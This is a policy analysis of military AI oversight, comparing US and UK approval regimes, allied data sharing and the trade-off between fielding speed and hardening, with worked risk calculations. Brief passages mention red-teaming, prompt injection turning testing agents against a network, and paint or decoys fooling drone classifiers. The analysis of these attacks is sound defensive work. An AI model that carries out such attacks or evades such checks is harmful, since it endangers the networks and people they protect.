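The Act doesn't apply if a company sells the drone's model only to defence ministries, but if the company also sells it to fire services, it must meet any requirements the Act sets for that civilian use. A ministry that buys a civilian product and uses it only for defence is still exempt for that use. If the army later lends its drone to the police for a search, the Act covers the police use. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

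A ministry can still benefit from the Act, because companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must test them against attacks and protect them from theft. The ministry could ask for evidence of both. That evidence would show little about how a model behaves with access to war plans, so the ministry would still need its own tests.

### British and American approval compared

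| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts | An authorising official for cybersecurity, and other officials for accident risks | The project's risk owner, with approval from more senior people as residual risk rises |
| By what test | The official's judgement, within the organisation's risk tolerance | Reasonably practicable precautions and a tolerable remaining risk, sometimes with a comparison to what the AI replaces |
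| On what evidence | A security plan, assessors' findings and a list of unresolved weaknesses | Tests inside and outside the operational design domain, security and hazard analyses, and an ethical risk assessment |
| When approval lapses | On a date the official sets, often after three years, or sooner if the risk changes | No fixed date in JSP 936, but teams must reassess after material changes |

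The American route makes it clearer who can stop a system from running on a network. The British route combines evidence better, since a team must consider attacks, accidents and ordinary errors together. A false crane capacity planted by an enemy is therefore less likely to be missed by both security staff and the model's developers. The American practice is better on expiry dates, because Britain's yearly statements cover whole organisations, and a system whose risk grows slowly might never trigger a new decision.

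Both countries have had trouble organising oversight above the level of individual systems. In October 2026, GAO recommended that the Pentagon's AI office set out who does what in its responsible AI forum and how often the forum should meet.

### When allies share a system but not a risk tolerance

Suppose six allies put their movement orders in a shared library, and each connects its own document assistant. If each assistant has a 2% chance a year of leaking the library, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11.4%. Britain then tightens its permissions and cuts its own chance to 0.5%. The combined chance is still

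$$1 - 0.995 \times 0.98^5 \approx 10.1\%$$

Britain has paid for a much safer assistant, but most of the risk to its orders comes from other countries' decisions. It is usually better for each country to control access to its own files than for all the allies to adopt the strictest country's limit, which would let one cautious member delay everyone. NATO is moving towards national control through data-centric security, which encrypts information and attaches detailed access rules to it, as EDA's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025) explains. Labelling the huge stock of old files is expensive and prone to error, and the labels can't control what a model reveals after an ally has trained it on the files.

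JSP 936 sets stricter rules for technology Britain receives than for technology it shares. Before Britain uses foreign AI or data, the RAISO must be satisfied that they meet British policy. When Britain shares its own AI, the RAISO only "should" check, as far as possible, that the ally will use it in line with that policy. Even the stricter duty is hard to fulfil if the ally keeps its training data and red-team results secret.

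Cole and Wilkinson report that Britain's August 2026 agreement with Ukraine lets it train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Few other sources could show as well how real launchers look under camouflage, but some of the footage probably contains Russian decoys that nobody has identified. British developers need to know who labelled each object and how the label was confirmed. If the confirmation came from a spy, Ukraine may have good reason not to reveal that.

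Differences in timing also cause problems. The US aims to offer new commercial models within 30 days of release, while JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. If the US replaces the model in a shared assistant before British testers finish, Britain must accept the new model on American evidence, stop using the assistant, or pay to keep the old version running.

Allies can share the drone's output more easily than they can accept each other's approval of it. Suppose the US accepts a model that labels one bus in 200 as a troop carrier, but Britain's limit is one in 500. British forces could still use the labels to decide where to look, if a second sensor or an analyst confirms each vehicle before anyone attacks it. Every label has to arrive with its confidence score, the model's version and the conditions in which testers approved the model. Otherwise a British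 officer may see only the words "troop carrier" on a map and assume that the label meets British standards.

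## Can risks be reduced without losing military advantage?

Soldiers have to work without a system while it is being made safer. The US Department of Defense now considers this delay a greater risk than fielding a flawed system, while its critics argue that haste will do more harm in the end. Which risk is greater depends on the system, because a faulty AI office assistant does far less harm than a drone that mistakes buses for troop carriers. Some delays also add no security, so they can be removed without increasing the risk.

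### The case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of January 9, 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth tells officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but the memo doesn't define alignment.

The argument behind the slogan is reasonable. Units that use a tool early learn what it is good for, and developers can use their complaints to improve the next version. An army that spends two years perfecting its first version gains no such experience in that time, and the model will be old when the tool reaches its units. Hegseth therefore wants to give AI to operators, collect feedback "within days not years" and release updates faster than an enemy can adapt to them.

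He counts ATOs, testing, certification and contracting among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, which probably includes many of the department's own rules on approval and testing, and can escalate other obstacles for an immediate decision. The memo gives no test for when a waiver is justified. It also puts the board under the research and engineering chief, Emil Michael, who has overseen the department's AI office since August 2025, so the official responsible for delivering AI quickly also controls the waivers.

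Hegseth defended the board in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez quotes him as calling barriers to AI development "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". This is a fair point, since approval is no use if it comes after the battle. Congress made a similar point when it told the department to weigh the harm of slowing AI against the benefit of new security rules.

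The strategy also launched seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil and a network of agents to support decisions from campaign planning to strikes. Each had six months to give a first demonstration, and each reports monthly on how fast it deploys. The measures requested in the memo cover speed, use and effect on missions, but not security. A project leader who pauses to fix a serious flaw will therefore look worse on speed, the main measure.

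Public evidence of the benefits is weaker than the claims made for them. Fortune (2026) reports Michael's claim that AI has greatly cut the time needed to write the department's mandatory reports to Congress, of which there were about 1,400 in 2020. That is a real saving, but it is little indication of how much harm a month's delay would do in combat.

### What slow approval costs

The best evidence for Hegseth's complaint is *Outpaced*, a study of ATOs by Carroll, a Space Force officer who was a fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, in which approval took up to 36 months. More than half of the projects were delayed because staff couldn't get logins or access to the right website. According to a playbook by government and industry specialists, cited in FedTech (2025), a first ATO takes six months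 to three years. The delay sometimes adds more than $1.5 million to a system's operating costs.

These figures come largely from people who want reform, and nobody seems to have better ones. Carroll searched public and internal government records for standard data on ATO times and found none. Programme managers start counting when they award the contract, while authorising officials start when they receive a complete file, so their honest figures for the same project can differ widely.

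Much of the delay seems to occur before anyone examines the system's security. Carroll describes an imaginary manager who wants to give a swarm of AI-enabled drones to the Air Force, Army and Navy. The manager first has to find an authorising official with power over such a system, but there is no directory. The Air Force department alone has had more than two dozen of these officials, with different forms and expectations. Some keep their blank forms on internal sites that the manager can't open. One real programme found an official with a backlog of more than a year.

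This part of the process may make security worse, because managers look for the official who asks the fewest questions. The later checks can also be weak, since few assessors have experience with ML and some have asked for documents about physical hardware when the software ran in a cloud. Carroll calls the result "compliance theater", in which people complete a checklist without understanding the risks.

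Slow approval can also leave known flaws in place. GovCIO Media's *DOD Accelerates Software Modernization with Agile DevSecOps Push* quotes the argument that software usually becomes less secure the longer its authorisation takes. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that lengthy ATOs had made it harder for the company to bring more secure designs to its government clouds. Carroll also reports a former intelligence officer's belief that civilians died because critical software fixes were waiting for approval, but cites no investigation that confirms it.

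Reformers have tried to fix the process since about 2013. They have had limited success because, according to Carroll, most reforms speed up the later steps. In 2018, for example, an Air Force unit called Kessel Run won approval for its method of building and testing software, so it could release updates without a new ATO for each one. This helps teams that are already inside the system, but a new company still has to find an official and learn the rules.

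The reforms also left incentives mostly unchanged. An authorising official may take the blame for a breach, but nobody holds them responsible for a delay. Section 1521 of the 2026 defence act is the main exception. It requires department-wide deadlines, a way to appeal, written reasons for delays and reports to Congress twice a year. It doesn't bind the intelligence agencies, so a system that uses raw intelligence may still need a second approval from them.

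Contractors cause delays as well as officials. Letteer and Sienkiewicz (2026), one of whom was the Marine Corps' authorising official, argue that the fault rarely lies with a single party and that many contractors arrive unprepared. Poor documents from suppliers could still cause delays even if a board waived government rules.

### What haste costs

A legal commentary, *Governance as a "Blocker"*, argues that the strategy wrongly treats oversight and speed as zero-sum. It says officials can now negotiate away rules that used to apply to every system. Contracts that allow "any lawful use" also leave the government to manage risks that suppliers used to help control. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts have reduced the number of purchasing staff who could judge whether a waiver is safe.

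GAO's October 2026 report suggests that the department's AI oversight was already weak. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that only three of 10 authorised posts for responsible AI were filled in February. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises GAO's findings, the council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they had in those months. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were incomplete. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations.

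GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases, respondents said no requirements matched the department's responsible-AI tenets, and in three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. Ten cases can't show how common these gaps are among the 378 uses the department has counted.

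The independent test office is also short of staff. GAO found that staff cuts had reduced its capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list in 2025. Military Times (2026) reports that the office had 45 positions by September of that year, which is almost four programmes for each position even if all of them were devoted to oversight.

Rushing can also delay a programme. Bennet (2026), in *GAO Report*, describes GAO's finding that immature technologies delayed the delivery of weapons. A programme that commits to a design too early may have to redo the work, which can take longer than proper testing would have.

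Another argument against haste is that commanders won't use systems they distrust. The department itself used to make this argument. As GAO explains, the 2022 plan presented responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and so speed up adoption.

The evidence for this is mixed. The West Point cadets changed their answers more often when told that the AI had been thoroughly tested, which suggests that testing can increase use. But they were responding to a description of the testing, so reassurance alone might have the same effect as a real test. GenAI.mil attracted well over a million users during a period of weak oversight, so distrust does not seem to stop people from using office tools. The argument is probably stronger for the drone, since an officer who orders a strike based on a false label may have to answer for it personally.

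### Is there a race, and does an early lead last?

Hegseth's reasoning depends on rivals moving fast enough to exploit an American delay. The public text of the strategy doesn't name any rivals or estimate how fast they are moving, though its classified annex might. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, write that competing states' pursuit of "intelligentized warfare" puts pressure on US forces to keep up. They don't measure how quickly those states are moving, but they warn that the pressure can reduce an organisation's tolerance for deep evaluation.

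Governments have misjudged such races before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, but the United States was ahead. The 2026 strategy describes the US military as ahead in adopting AI. If so, it can more easily spend a few months hardening its systems than a country that is behind.

An early lead in models may not last long. On one hacking test, downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about seven months. If an army's rival gets an equal model seven months after the army could first use its own, a one-month delay loses a seventh of the advantage and a six-month delay loses most of it. A short lead makes each month matter more, as Hegseth argues, but it also limits the total advantage the army can gain, while stolen weights or a backdoor can cause harm for years.

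The advantage from experience with AI may last longer than the advantage from access to a particular model. Units that have worked with AI for two years know when to trust it, and a rival can't get that knowledge by downloading a model. This is the strategy's best argument, but it depends on the department learning from what it does. In a report on how federal agencies buy AI, GAO found that department policy did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including lessons about testing requirements. If the department fields AI quickly without recording what went wrong, it takes on the risks of speed and gets only part of the benefit.

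A rival that rushes to deploy machine learning will field systems that are easier to fool. An army that has studied ways to fool machine learning, so that it can protect its own systems, will be better prepared to exploit the rival's.

### A worked comparison

An invented example shows how the choice depends on what is at stake. Suppose a system in full use provides 2 units of benefit a month, and a successful attack would do 100 units of harm. The yearly chance of a successful attack is 10% before hardening and 4% afterwards, and hardening takes six months. The owners compare their options over three years.

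If they field the system now and never harden it, the expected loss is 3 × 0.10 × 100 = 30 units. If they wait until it is hardened, they lose six months of benefit and then face the lower risk for two and a half years:

$$6 \times 2 + 2.5 \times 0.04 \times 100 = 12 + 10 = 22$$

They could also field it at once with restrictions that keep 70% of the benefit and limit the loss from an attack to 20 units, then lift the restrictions after hardening:

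$$6 \times 2 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.10 \times 20 + 10 = 3.6 + 1 + 10 = 14.6$$

A fourth option is to use the system fully from the first day while hardening it. The table shows all four options, first with these losses and then with every loss from an attack cut to a fifth.

| Choice | Lost benefit | Expected loss from attacks | Total | Total with smaller losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use now, no hardening | 0 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
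| Wait for hardening | 12 | 10 | 22 | 14 |
| Restricted use during hardening | 3.6 | 11 | 14.6 | 5.8 |
| Full use during hardening | 0 | 15 | 15 | 3 |

Hegseth's general claim holds for the system with smaller losses, where waiting is the worst choice. For the system with larger losses, the worst choice is fielding it and then neglecting its security, so no single rule about speed fits both systems.

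Most of the gain comes from hardening the system at some point. With the larger losses, restrictions save only another 0.4 units. They cost 3.6 units in lost benefit and remove 80% of the loss from an attack in the first half-year, so they are worthwhile when an attack would cost more than

$$\frac{3.6}{0.5 \times 0.10 \times 0.8} = 90$$

Waiting becomes the cheapest choice only above 840 units, which might describe a system connected to nuclear weapons.

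The advantage of allowing full use during hardening depends on people doing the work after they have the system. In *Outpaced*, the imaginary authorising official demands every control before approval, for fear that the programme will stop improving security afterwards. That fear is sensible, because the expected cost doubles from 15 to 30 if hardening never happens. Restricting use until the work is finished gives the owners a reason to finish it.

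The example has serious limits. Nobody knows the yearly chance of a successful attack to within a factor of two, and an error that large can change which option is better. If the chances with and without hardening are both half as large as assumed, the expected loss is 15 for fielding the system unhardened and 17 for waiting. Hardening may also fail, as many published defences have. If the risk stays at 10%, the expected loss from waiting is 37, compared with 30 for fielding the system at once.

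Restrictions may also fail. If staff get around them and the full 100 units are at risk during the first six months, the loss under restricted use rises from 14.6 to 18.6. Restricted use is still better than waiting, but full use during hardening would have been better for the owners.

The average loss is also the same for a 10% chance of losing 100 units as for a certain loss of 10, but a shared flaw that blinds every drone at once is worse than the same losses spread over years. Six months without the drone does much more harm in wartime than in peacetime, so the owners should repeat the calculation for a war that starts next month.

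### Strict checks where the consequences are worst

Restricted use works best in a tiered system, where the checks depend on how much harm a failure could do. An assistant that only searches unclassified manuals could go into use after a few days of automated tests. Before the assistant gets access to movement orders, a red team should try to bypass its permissions. Analysts could use the drone's labels to decide where to look long before testers allow anyone to rely on those labels for a strike.

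The department already does something similar with ordinary software. Iron Bank, its store of scanned software packages, gives each package a risk assessment instead of a pass or fail. According to GovCIO Media's *DOD Expands DevSecOps to Accelerate Software Deployment*, it holds more than 1,500 packages, most of them commercial. "We put insecure software in production all the time," one speaker says there, adding that staff attach caveats and are careful about where people use it. For an ML system, software has to enforce the caveats as limits, because a busy officer may not read a written warning.

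Carroll proposes a version of this for ATOs. Officials would publish a short list of critical controls that every system must meet before use. AI red teams would then attack each system continuously, and its owners would fix the weaknesses that matter most to the mission. The Defense Innovation Board, a group of advisers to the department, had suggested skipping the approval and fining suppliers if something went wrong. Carroll rejects this because a fine can't recover a stolen secret.

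Defence organisations can now afford to have AI agents continuously test their systems for weaknesses to ordinary hacking. At the $168 median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins, a weekly test would cost about $8,700 a year. These tests would not show whether paint can fool the drone. Carroll also warns that a central collection of every system's weaknesses would be an obvious target. The agents would need tight limits too, because a prompt injection could turn them against the network they are testing.

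### Approvals and platforms that others can reuse

An approval in one armed service does not automatically count in another. A second official often wants different controls and documents, and may not know that the first approval exists. Carroll proposes that one valid ATO should allow use across the department for defined types of system that meet the critical controls. Officials would have to argue for any exceptions, which might include nuclear command systems, new piloted fighters and nuclear submarines.

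Suppose five headquarters want the same document assistant, a full assessment takes nine months of staff time, and checking another headquarters' assessment takes one. Five separate assessments would take 45 months of staff time, while one assessment and four checks would take 13.

But reusing an assessment also spreads its mistakes. If the first assessors have a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw and the others check only the paperwork, the flaw has a 10% chance of reaching all five headquarters. Five independent assessments would almost certainly find it, although assessors who follow the same checklist tend to miss the same things. The department could use 12 of the 32 months it saves for a good red team and still save 20.

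Approved platforms also save work by providing computers, logins, monitoring and network protection that officials have already checked. According to Carroll, an application built for such a platform can inherit more than 80% of the controls it needs. If the assistant needs 400 controls, its developers might have to handle fewer than 80 themselves.

Those 80 include what the assistant may read and which tools it may use, so the platform removes routine work and lets people concentrate on the more important risks. It helps less with the drone, whose camera and onboard computer are hard to include in a cloud service.

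### The September 2026 software rules

The Department of War made parts of this approach compulsory in *Accelerated Mission Software*, the instruction in force since September 8. It sets up a shared catalogue of approved platforms, tools and software components. These must produce standard, machine-readable evidence about what the software contains, how developers built it and what security scans found. Authorising officials must accept that evidence instead of repeating the assessment. Earlier guidance only encouraged them to do so.

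The evidence must also list known weaknesses and remaining risks, because an official who reuses an approval needs to know what the first official accepted. Even with automated checks, projects must arrange periodic tests by independent government teams, which look for routes into the system that the automated tools missed.

The rules for AI-assisted programming also combine speed and caution. The department encourages developers to use AI but bars them from putting non-public code into unapproved services. Harper reports that suppliers of approved services must guarantee that they won't use the department's data or prompts to train models for others.

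The instruction requires human approval only for AI-written changes to security- or safety-critical functions, which makes the work manageable. If AI helps a team produce 300 changes a week and each careful review takes two hours, reviewing them all would take 600 hours. If a tenth affect critical functions, reviewing only those would take 60 hours. The remaining changes still need checks as strict as those for human code, but software can do much of that work. The weak point is deciding which changes are critical, because an edit to a file reader could look harmless but let an attacker in.

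Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, another official publication, makes the case for oversight more bluntly than the January strategy, telling the department's software teams that "governance is not overhead". It cites research in which organisations that adopted AI coding quickly without matching oversight produced lower-quality code with more duplication. If this is right, teams that skip reviews will later spend some of the time they save on repairs.

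### Whether these measures save time

One of the clearest results comes from a civilian body, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which cut the time needed to grant a system authority to operate (ATO) from more than a year to about 35 days. The figure comes from an interview with the agency's former chief information officer, published by Secureframe, a company that sells compliance software. It shows that a security agency can approve systems much faster, but a civilian agency has fewer secrets than a military one and does not approve weapons.

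Military claims such as "ATO in a day" describe real achievements, according to Carroll, but almost always by teams that had already built automated checks and knew their authorising official. First-time applicants can't expect the same. The September instruction is too recent for there to be figures on its results, and it doesn't help a new company find an authorising official.

The department could record when each project first asks for approval, when security work starts and when the ATO arrives. Comparing these times with what red teams find afterwards would show whether faster approvals let through more serious flaws. The twice-yearly reports to Congress under Section 1521 would be a natural place for these figures.
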